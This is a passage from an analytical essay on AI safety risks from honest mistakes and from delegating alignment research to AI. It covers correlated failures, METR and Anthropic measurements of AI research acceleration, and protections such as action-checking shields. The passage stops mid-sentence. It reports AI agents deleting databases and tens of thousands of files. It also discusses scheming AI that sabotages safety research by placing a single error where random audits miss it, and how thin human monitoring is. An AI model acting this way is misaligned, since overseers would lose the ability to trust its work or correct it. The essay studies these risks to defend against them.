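People seldom all make the same mistake at once. If one control-room operator misreads a gauge, a colleague with different training and experience will often read it correctly. But when a thousand organisations run the same AI model, every copy has the same learned behaviour, with the same gaps. Many systems can then fail at the same time for the same reason, which is called a correlated failure.

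Suppose 1,000 towns each use an AI system to run their water supply, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing this year. The expected number of failures is 10, whether the systems are independent or identical. If they are independent, the number will nearly always be close to 10, and the chance that more than 25 will fail is less than 1 in 50,000. If they are identical and face the same conditions, there is a 99 percent chance that none will fail and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will.

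This matters when the harm grows faster than the number of failures. If ten towns lose their water, their neighbours can send tankers, but if a thousand do, there may be no neighbours with water to spare. A simple model sets the harm equal to the square of the number of failures, so ten failures do 100 units of harm and 1,000 do a million.

| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance that at least 100 fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail | Expected harm |
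|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent systems | 10 | Below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 110 |
| Ten independent models, each in 100 towns | 10 | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ | 1,090 |
| One model in all 1,000 towns | 10 | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |

Using one model everywhere makes the expected harm about 90 times as great as with independent systems, even though each town is equally safe either way. A town that tests only its own system would see no difference. Using ten models almost eliminates the chance of total failure, but it raises the chance of losing at least 100 towns from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. That is a good trade if neighbours can cope with the loss of 100 towns but not 1,000.

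Real systems fall somewhere between these cases. Copies of the same model receive different inputs, so a leaking pipe in one town will not cause an error in another. They fail together only if something affects all of them, such as a heatwave or a faulty software update. Suppose half of each system's risk comes from a shared cause and half from local conditions. The chance that all 1,000 fail is still about 0.5 percent, so halving the shared risk only halves the chance of disaster.

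Buying AI systems from different suppliers may not make their errors independent either. The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained separately often agreed on the same wrong answer, and the Go-playing vision transformer shared KataGo's weakness. Competing language models probably share more training data than most human experts do, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

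Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not start, so staff had to repair them by hand. No attacker was involved, and the update had passed the company's checks.

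The outage was very costly but far from catastrophic for humanity, which is some evidence that societies can withstand large correlated failures. Shared software can also make repairs faster, as it did for Waymo. But faster repairs help less when most of the damage happens before anyone notices the problem.

### Stopping the error in time

DeepMind's case is strongest on the last premise. Shah and colleagues argue that when there is no adversary, standard safety engineering, such as testing, can reduce risks drastically. They say it has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though partly because severe harm is such a high bar, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They therefore consider severe harm from AI mistakes significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and only briefly list ways to reduce it further.

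An honest mistake does seem easier to stop than a hostile plan. A simple barrier may be enough, because the system has no reason to resist correction, whereas a system with a wrong goal may hide what it is doing or try another way once someone blocks it.

Shah and colleagues also argue that where attackers are a concern, defences strong enough to stop them should prevent harm from mistakes too. This is true of only some defences. Railway's computers accepted the PocketOS deletion because the token was valid. Checking who sent a command helps against outsiders but not against a trusted agent acting on a false belief. A rule that gives each program only the access its job requires would have prevented the deletion. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this rule for AI, along with devices that shut a system down when it crosses a safety limit. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its setup process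 made it easy to create a token with access to the whole account.

The comparison with human mistakes is weaker when machines act faster than people can respond. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. The agent did this because it mishandled Windows junctions, which are folders that point to other folders (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). At about 480 files a second, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost nearly 5,000 files.

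The stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how speed can make an error grow. An investment firm used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading but did not account for price. High-speed trading firms began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss the same afternoon.

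An automatic safeguard helped end the crash by pausing trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, after which prices stopped falling and began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary engineering can control fast machines. But a missile in flight can't be safely paused or cancelled the way trades can.

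The flash crash is an imperfect example of an honest mistake. The selling program followed fixed rules rather than learned ones. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was also placing orders that day that he meant to cancel, and later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market. Investigators still disagree about how much he and the selling program each contributed.

Human checks have worked when there was more time. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and because ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

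It is uncertain whether Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war, as is often claimed, because he could not order a launch himself and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. The case does show that a warning system can make an honest mistake where an error could start a nuclear war, and that a person can catch it. Petrov had several minutes to think, a source of evidence other than the satellites, and little trust in the new system.

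AI could remove each of these advantages. If a warning system and the check on it each miss 10 percent of false alarms independently, only 1 percent get past both. If the person checking just reads the AI's summary, or the check is another copy of the same model, the figure may be close to 10 percent. People would also trust a system with an excellent record more than Petrov trusted his satellites, which would make automation bias more likely.

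People are already checking AI less in lower-stakes work. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who said that colleagues rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Amazon had held a meeting about a series of outages, and an internal document initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor. The company said that only one of the outages involved AI, but acknowledged that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

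Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a person should have to approve every action an AI system takes. They expect that reviewers would approve actions without real scrutiny, or that systems requiring approval would lose out to less safe competitors. They prefer monitoring that calls in people only when necessary. Most businesses have good reason to pay for this, and they can often slow the system down, keep backups or limit early failures to one place. Armed forces have fewer of these options. Backups can't undo the destruction of a city, and a 48-hour delay on launching a missile would defeat the purpose of an early warning system.

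## Delegating safety research to AI with uneven skills

Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* points out that an aligned assistant may build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. This is probably the most direct route from an honest mistake to an existential disaster. If people rely on the assistant's safety research to build a more powerful successor, and nobody notices that the research is wrong, they may hand a great deal of power to a system with the wrong goal. This could happen even if the assistant never controls a missile or a water supply.

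A system that makes an honest mistake usually does not resist correction, but that advantage would disappear here. Although the assistant would help fix its error, the successor might hide its goal or prevent people from changing it.

DeepMind's reasons for setting mistakes aside don't apply to this route either. Shah and colleagues count something as a mistake only if the AI's outputs directly cause harm, but a bad safety argument does harm only through the system people build because of it. If that system knowingly caused harm, they would classify the harm as misalignment.

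Most errors in safety research would not end this way. A wrong argument can have a true conclusion, so the successor might turn out well for reasons nobody understood. People might also notice the problem while the successor was still weak enough to correct.

### How safety work can look finished

As Toner points out, AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can score each attempt. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

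Suppose a company must finish two jobs before it releases its next model, and each would take people 20 months. The first is to make the model more capable. A computer can check 18 months of this work, and the other 2 months require human judgment. The second is to make the model safe. A computer can check 10 months of this work, and the other 10 months go to judging whether the arguments for the model's safety are sound. If AI does the checkable work four times as fast and people still do the judging, the capability work takes 18/4 + 2 = 6.5 months and the safety work takes 10/4 + 10 = 12.5 months.

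The company therefore has a finished model and six months of safety work left. If it lets AI judge the arguments too, at the same fourfold speed, the safety work takes 20/4 = 5 months and finishes before the model does. But the schedule would be the same whether the AI's judgments were good or bad.

The share of finished work that is sound depends on how well it is checked. Suppose an AI system produces 100 programs and 100 safety arguments, and 20 of each are sound.

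| Work | Sound work accepted | Flawed work accepted | Share of accepted work that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, checked by automatic tests | 19 of 20 | 1.6 of 80 on average | 92% |
| Safety arguments, checked by reviewers | 19 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 28% |

The AI is equally good at both jobs, but the company ends up with mostly sound programs and mostly flawed safety arguments. If the company also trains the AI on the reviewers' decisions, it will reward 48 flawed arguments along with the 19 sound ones. The AI may then get better at writing arguments that reviewers accept without getting better at safety research.

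Experiments can fail in the same way. The CoinRun agents seemed to be pursuing the coin because the coin was always next to the wall. An AI researcher that designed both the training levels and the safety test might put the coin by the wall in both. The agent would pass, and the researcher would honestly report that it had learned the right goal.

### METR's new tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models' "time horizons". A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage.

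Capabilities were still growing exponentially on work that a computer can check. METR's original plot showed the length of tasks AI could complete doubling every four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. By the same account, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

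The results were much weaker on two tasks that required judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both skills matter for safety research. Designing an evaluation requires working out how a system could go wrong and what observation would reveal it, and answering many questions about future systems depends mainly on judging whether an argument is good.

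Some newer models are better at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This result and the finding that no design was useful can both be true if the bar is lower than what a METR researcher would want to use.

Even on checkable work, a time horizon of a week doesn't mean people can safely delegate a week's work. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect. Even 98 percent may be too low for a long safety argument. If the argument has ten steps and each is independently 98 percent likely to be right, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

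Real research also seems to be harder for AI than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons that forecasters inferred from a separate index of AI capabilities. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust the extrapolations, though it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

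AI's uneven skills only partly follow the divide between checkable work and judgment. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's own measurements. Its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A computer could probably test much of that code, so some checkable work is still hard for the agents.

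### How much research AI already leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure is one of the measures the company proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its model development. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude evaluator rated the tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own). AI "leads" at AL4, where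 it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. No work reached AL5, but more than 90 percent was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

Claude rated its own contribution, which is the obvious weakness. If Claude tends to overlook small human corrections, both the investigator and the evaluator may overlook them. Still, if the method was the same for both months, a modest bias could not explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent. The figure covers AI research in general, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

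METR also examined Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. Other outsiders can't fully check the findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

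METR's small pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a more concrete example of the speed-up. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Timing the script is enough to score this task, without anyone having to judge an argument. The pilot can't show whether the newer model would help as much with safety research.

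If capabilities advance twice as fast, people have half as long to prepare for any level of capability, so safety research would have to move twice as fast to keep up.

### Incompetence and sabotage

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether AI could do enough of this research in time. He thinks there is a real chance of success, but he sees failure to automate the research as one of the main ways people could fail to align AI. He separates the problems that arise even if the AI is trying to help from those that arise if it is scheming, or deliberately undermining the work to gain power.

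With a helpful AI, the central problem is evaluating its work. Carlsmith ranks kinds of research by how hard they are to evaluate. Research that aims to improve a number, such as a test score, is the easiest. Ordinary experimental science is harder because researchers have to interpret the results, but they can repeat an experiment or test a new prediction. Conceptual research is the hardest because it relies on arguments that no available experiment can settle, such as an argument that a training method will still work on a system far more intelligent than its developers.

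People can also trust a result because of the process that produced it. They trust a calculator without redoing the sum because calculators have a long record on sums that people can check. No process has such a record for aligning systems smarter than people, because nobody has aligned one.

Carlsmith also notes that there are few examples of excellent alignment research to train on, and that companies may not put enough effort into making models good at it. Either problem could leave a well-meaning AI too unskilled for the job.

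Sabotage is a different problem because the AI chooses where the errors go. Suppose reviewers thoroughly check a random 10 percent of 1,000 research results. If a helpful but incompetent AI got 200 of them wrong, the reviewers will find about 20 errors and realise that they can't rely on the rest. A saboteur may need only one wrong result in the right place, and the reviewers have a 90 percent chance of missing it.

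Random checks are therefore much better at exposing incompetence than at exposing sabotage. They still depend on reviewers' ability to recognise errors, which is the scarcest skill in conceptual research.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model lacks skill or has a motive to do the work badly. Either could explain why a model does worse when the prompt calls its work safety research. Training it on more examples could help if it lacks skill, but would not remove such a motive.

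### Mediocre research that people trust

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, criticises work on getting useful results safely from AI systems that may be plotting against their developers. Wentworth expects the first systems able to transform research to be more dangerous as bad advisers than as schemers. For example, a company might ask such a system how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If the answer looks good but has a flaw that nobody at the company can see, the company could build the superintelligence and lose control of it. Monitoring the first system for plots would not prevent this, because its flawed answer was an honest mistake.

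The blogger titotal makes a broader argument in *Slopworld 2035* (2025), which imagines a disaster caused by mediocre AI that people trust with too much. On this view, AI can be very dangerous without surpassing people if it impresses them enough that they give it jobs it can't do.

The strongest evidence for Wentworth's argument is the consultant experiment, in which GPT-4's wrong but well-written recommendations impressed the graders. Safety researchers would know far more about their subject than those graders knew about the fictional company, but they would be judging work on questions nobody has answered.

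An AI's honesty protects the company only if the AI also knows its own limits. If it recognized that it didn't know how to align a successor, it could say so, and the company could then stop. But the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were badly overconfident, and an AI with the same flaw could sincerely say it knew how to align a successor when it didn't.

Wentworth's argument is less convincing about what happens next, because it depends on a flaw that causes no visible trouble in weaker systems but matters enormously in a stronger one. A successor that behaves well only while people can shut it down would have such a flaw. Other flaws would cause smaller failures first, and researchers could learn from them. How often each kind would occur is largely a guess. The argument also gives little reason to ignore sabotage, because a company could have both problems at once.

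### Experiments in place of judgment

The most natural reply is that much safety research is experimental. Researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model lie less, or whether a probe detects deception, without settling any philosophical question. Carlsmith thinks that AI could speed up such experiments enormously, and that the experiments would also help with conceptual research. For instance, researchers could plant errors in safety arguments and measure how often a reviewer finds them.

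OpenAI hopes for something similar. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says this system could also do alignment research.

This reply is right about much of the work, but somebody has to decide what to test, and METR's researchers found no AI-designed evaluation useful. If AI can run a thousand experiments a day but can't choose good ones, people still have to choose them. They could choose a few and have AI run many variations of each, which would be a gain, though smaller than the number of experiments suggests.

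Results from experiments on today's models also may not hold for their successors. A method that works on ten generations of models may fail on the eleventh if that model is the first to recognise when researchers are testing it. Deciding whether the earlier results still apply itself requires judgment. Planted errors have a similar limit, since researchers can plant only the kinds of error they have already thought of.

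### AI reviewers

A company could reduce the amount people have to review by asking several AI systems to look for flaws in each argument and accepting only the arguments that all of them approve. In the earlier example, one reviewer accepted 95 percent of sound arguments and 60 percent of flawed ones. Five independent reviewers would all approve, on average, 0.95⁵ × 20 ≈ 15.5 sound arguments and 0.6⁵ × 80 ≈ 6.2 flawed ones, so 71 percent of the accepted arguments would be sound, compared with 28 percent for one reviewer.

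Now suppose the reviewers share a blind spot. Half of the flawed arguments contain an error that none of them can see, and each reviewer accepts only 20 percent of the other half. A single reviewer still accepts 60 percent of flawed arguments, so a test of one reviewer would give the same result as before. But all five reviewers accept all 40 arguments in the blind spot. Only 15.5 of about 55.5 accepted arguments are sound, or 28 percent, which is no better than with one reviewer.

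Current evidence doesn't show which case is closer to the truth for safety arguments. The blind spot that KataGo shared with a different type of network is a reason not to assume independence. Kaddour and colleagues' agents were also poor reviewers of their own model's code, though newer models may be better. But METR found that models still judge philosophical arguments worse than people do, and judging those should be harder than judging code.

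The reviewers also don't need to match the best human philosophers to be useful. A reviewer that finds a real error helps even if it misses ten others, because a person can often confirm an error much more easily than find it. The danger is in treating a review that finds no errors as proof that the argument is sound.

### Whether judgment will improve in time

METR's results on evaluation design suggest that AI's judgment is improving, so AI may not always be bad at this work.

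However, safety depends on whether AI's judgment becomes good enough before companies rely on it. The length of checkable tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 to 4 months, which means it grows eight- to tenfold in a year. No common scale exists for comparing that growth with an improvement in judgment, and METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Companies may therefore have to decide whether to rely on AI's judgment without knowing if it is good enough.

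Forecasts have not helped much so far. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress that is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment.

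### The final decision

People can also keep the decision about the successor for themselves. OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If that remains true, no AI system can build an unaligned successor without human approval.

But people's approval is only as reliable as their understanding of the research, and as AI does more of the research, people see a smaller part of it. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for further checks each week, and that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Those checks look for dangerous behaviour by agents, and a company could review its safety arguments much more closely. Even so, if AI produces thousands of pages of research, the people in charge will probably read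 a summary, which an AI system may also have written.

One advantage of human control is that people can refuse to build a successor even when they lack the expertise to judge the case for its safety. They would have to treat an argument they can't judge as a reason to wait. In the example of the two 20-month jobs, waiting would mean leaving a finished model unused for six months, while competitors might accept an AI's word that theirs was safe.

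## Which protections work against honest mistakes

People who can't judge the case for a system's safety can always wait. But if they wait for proof that it will never make a mistake, they will wait forever, so they need a standard that a real system could meet.

### What a guarantee can cover

The strictest standard is a worst-case guarantee, which means that a system never fails in a specified way on any input. A good test score is much weaker evidence because it describes average performance on inputs like those in the test. In 2018, Christiano argued that good average performance isn't enough for powerful systems, which could quickly do irreversible damage even if they failed only rarely or only in new situations. But he wanted the worst-case guarantee only for malign failures, which he thought developers might be able to eliminate, unlike benign ones.

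He argues that training adjusts a network according to what it does on the training examples, so a part that never affects the output during training does not become skilled. A malign failure takes skill, because the system has to pursue the unintended goal competently. It must therefore use parts of the network that were active in training, even if a new situation makes them act differently. Researchers who could interpret those parts could look for the problem using the training data they already have, without imagining every situation the system might meet.

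The CoinRun agents illustrate the difference. The agent that ran past a moved coin was using the same skills as in training, and a researcher able to read its network might have noticed earlier that the coin had little effect on its moves. The agent that became helpless when the contrast changed lacked a skill. A network can become helpless without containing a plan for it, so there may be nothing to find until someone changes the contrast.

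Christiano suggested three ways to get a worst-case guarantee, and thought they would work much better if the overseer was considerably smarter than the system. Rohin Shah raised doubts about all three in the comments.

One method is adversarial training, in which a second program searches for inputs that make the system fail and developers train the system on them. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so a day of searching would find 16 failures and a year would find 24. If 100,000 copies of the system later ran for a year and encountered failures at the same rate, they would find 41. Shah worried that developers would have to find every failure, because the system has to encounter only one that they missed, and that they would struggle to know when none were left.

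Another method is verification, a mathematical proof that no input leads to a specified bad output. Shah objected that nobody can write a good specification of what people want. Christiano hoped to use a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification. Shah suspected that a proof would then have to consult this model far more often than training does. Christiano replied that this isn't always true, since some properties are easy for a network to satisfy, and Shah accepted this.

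The last method is transparency, which means reading the network's internal workings. Shah thought it would add safety without guaranteeing it, because researchers probably can't be sure that their tools reveal every failure in a form they understand. Christiano also saw a danger that if developers repeatedly train away the failures their tools reveal, the remaining failures may be ones the tools can't detect.

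So a guarantee against malign failures is still only a hope. Even if Christiano is right about what a guarantee can cover, a blackout lasts just as long when the agent that caused it meant well, and he doesn't dispute this. The sensible requirement for honest mistakes is a failure rate low enough for the stakes. Suppose a society will accept 0.01 expected deaths a year from some system. If each failure kills ten people, the system may fail once every 1,000 years. If each failure kills ten million, it may fail only once every billion years, so in practice it must never fail.

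*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has the same problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one tolerates occasional errors, so it works only where an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions. According to the sketch, the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet that condition.

### More capable systems

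Shah and colleagues at DeepMind recommend making AI systems more capable as the main protection against mistakes. For situations that need more assurance, they suggest keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings, checking each action before it takes effect, and releasing systems in stages.

Hägele and colleagues examined which errors remain as models become more capable. They gave general-knowledge questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes and grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models did better on every group and improved fastest on the hardest. On those hardest questions, bias (the consistent part of the error) shrank faster than variance (the part that changes between attempts). The researchers saw the same pattern in small networks that they trained to imitate a program searching step by step for the lowest point of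 a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, they learned the goal of the search faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Errors that vary between attempts can, in principle, be reduced simply by trying several times and combining the results. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each of a set of science questions 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Doubling the group size halved the variance but left the bias unchanged. If a grid agent's plans have a variance of 0.09 and a squared bias of 0.01, averaging nine plans would cut the total error from 0.10 to 0.09/9 + 0.01 = 0.02.

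No amount of averaging would bring the error below 0.01, because averaging can't correct a mistake that the agent makes in every plan. The agent also has to finish averaging before it acts, because if it burns out the line, it can't undo the damage and try again. In a long series of actions, it would have to average before each one.

The forum user RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence measures the share of error that is inconsistent, which can rise even as errors become rarer. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 1,000 tasks, 20 of them inconsistent, and its successor makes 10, 8 of them inconsistent. The inconsistent share rises from 50 to 80 percent, even though the successor makes fewer inconsistent errors. RobertM adds that the results on model size were mixed. In another family of models, Gemma 3, the share fell with size on four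 of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it to make clear that the measure is a share of total error. He still defends the paper, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but that this puts little direct pressure on how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. He also considers the link between longer tasks and inconsistency much firmer than the findings on model size.

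That link has its critics too. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which sorts questions by how long models reason about them, doesn't settle the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that models reason longer about harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent with one another. This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, all but one became slightly more consistent. Perhaps models reason for a long time when they are already lost. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes, so developers couldn't tell what to repair even from a correct figure.

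### Accuracy and reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined whether AI agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. The customer service test originally had 50 tasks, but the team left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They used twelve measures, in four groups:

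| Quality | How the team tested it | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Modest gains on rewording; most models already did well on the rest |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Better calibrated, but no better at telling successes from failures on the assistant tasks |
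| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules in the customer service tasks | Far fewer violations, though rare severe ones remain |

Accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, the average of the first three qualities, improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and tiny on the more open-ended assistant tasks. Accuracy and reliability are only loosely related among the three lowest-ranked agents on the study's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Their accuracy is 16.7, 27.9 and 52.8 percent, and their reliability scores are 0.69, 0.72 and 0.73.

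Part of this gap comes from how the score is calculated. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency of outcome on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five, while an agent that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. A model that improves from almost always failing to usually succeeding can therefore get a lower consistency score.

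Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score that was independent of accuracy, and knowing in advance that an agent will fail is useful. But someone who only wants fewer mistakes would prefer the agent that succeeds three times out of five. The team also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of the work agents do. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might have changed the results.

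The robustness tests are harder to dismiss. Models generally handled tool failures well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, which is about as small as a distribution shift can be. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task.

Greater capability therefore reduces the number of honest mistakes but doesn't make the remaining ones easy to foresee. It protects best on tasks that developers can measure and train for, so the gaps they don't know about remain.

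### Keeping AI out of extreme-stakes jobs

A ban on using AI in jobs with extreme stakes is the only one of DeepMind's four protections that doesn't depend on how well any machine performs. If an AI system has no control over nuclear weapons, it can't launch one by mistake, however strangely it behaves in a crisis. But the people who write the ban have to know which jobs have extreme stakes, and in research they may not know.

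The stakes of a job can also change after a system has started doing it. Suppose a city uses AI to send out ambulances, and a typical error delays help for one patient by a few minutes. Then an earthquake injures thousands of people. The stakes become far higher just as the calls stop resembling anything in the system's training. A regulator who judged the job by an ordinary week would have allowed the system. The city could require human dispatchers to step in during an emergency, but they would take over when the job is hardest, perhaps after years without practice.

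Jagged competence makes bans harder to maintain. If an AI system beats human dispatchers on ordinary calls, the city can count the lives it loses each year by not using it. The disaster that the ban prevents may never have happened anywhere. Officials would have to accept deaths they can count to avoid a danger they can't measure, and the number of those deaths would rise with each improvement in the system's average performance.

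A less drastic option is to lower the stakes. Power grid operators could let an agent control one district at a time and keep enough spare capacity to cover its loss, so that a national blackout would require many errors. This would meet the conditions of the debate-based safety case. These measures wouldn't help much if copies of the agent ran every district and all failed together.

The sketch suggests that a careful developer might be able to have early versions of highly capable AI do alignment research while keeping the stakes low. That is reasonable for the AI's own actions, since people can throw away a bad result. But the stakes also depend on how people use the findings.

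### Checking each action

A shield is a separate system that checks each action the AI proposes and allows only those it can verify are safe. Shah and colleagues cite an AI system for cooling data centres that used a shield, among other measures, to stay within safe operating limits.

Shields can provide a worst-case guarantee against honest mistakes, as long as engineers can define the harm precisely. Suppose a shield blocks every command that would send more than 100 megawatts through a particular power line. The agent may be a huge network that nobody understands, but the shield is a few lines of arithmetic, so engineers can prove that no such command will get past it, whatever input the agent receives, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Christiano doubted that developers could eliminate all benign failures, which is consistent with their being able to rule out a particular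 one.

But the engineers' proof relies on a recorded limit for the line, which may be wrong. If the line is worn and can safely carry only 70 megawatts, the shield will still let the agent send 85 and burn it out, because both rely on the same outdated records. A sensor that measured the line's temperature would give the shield independent information. Boeing's revised MCAS uses two sensors and also limits how far it can move the tail, which still helps if both sensors are wrong.

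A shield that checks one action at a time can miss harm that builds up across several actions. Suppose a town has ten water pumps and can manage without any three. A shield that allows the agent to switch off any single pump will allow it to switch off all ten, one after another. Engineers can prevent this by making the shield count the pumps still running, but only if they anticipate the problem.

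Many harms cannot be counted or measured. Nobody can write a formula that recognises every way the police might close a road, or every flaw in an argument about AI safety. Developers could train a second network to recognise such cases, but it would also make mistakes, quite possibly in the same unusual situations as the agent. Shields therefore give the least protection in work that depends on judgment, where today's systems also tend to be weakest.

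Blocking an AI system's action isn't always safe. A data centre can switch to simpler controls for a while, but an aircraft in a dive still needs some flight command.

When neither acting nor waiting is clearly safe, a system could ask a person what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that an agent can avoid catastrophe this way under certain conditions. Their agent usually follows what it has learned, but it asks a human mentor when the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. Over time, its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and it asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions. The proof assumes that the mentor always answers, that the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and that what is right in one situation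 is nearly as good in a similar one. The mentor must also be very safe, since the agent does only about as well. If the mentor's decisions can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to agents that must also perform well at a task when some errors are permanent. But learning may be extremely slow. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the 2024 bound on how far the agent falls short of the mentor shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many decisions with one feature and about 2 million times as many with ten. A real agent would also need a good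 detector of 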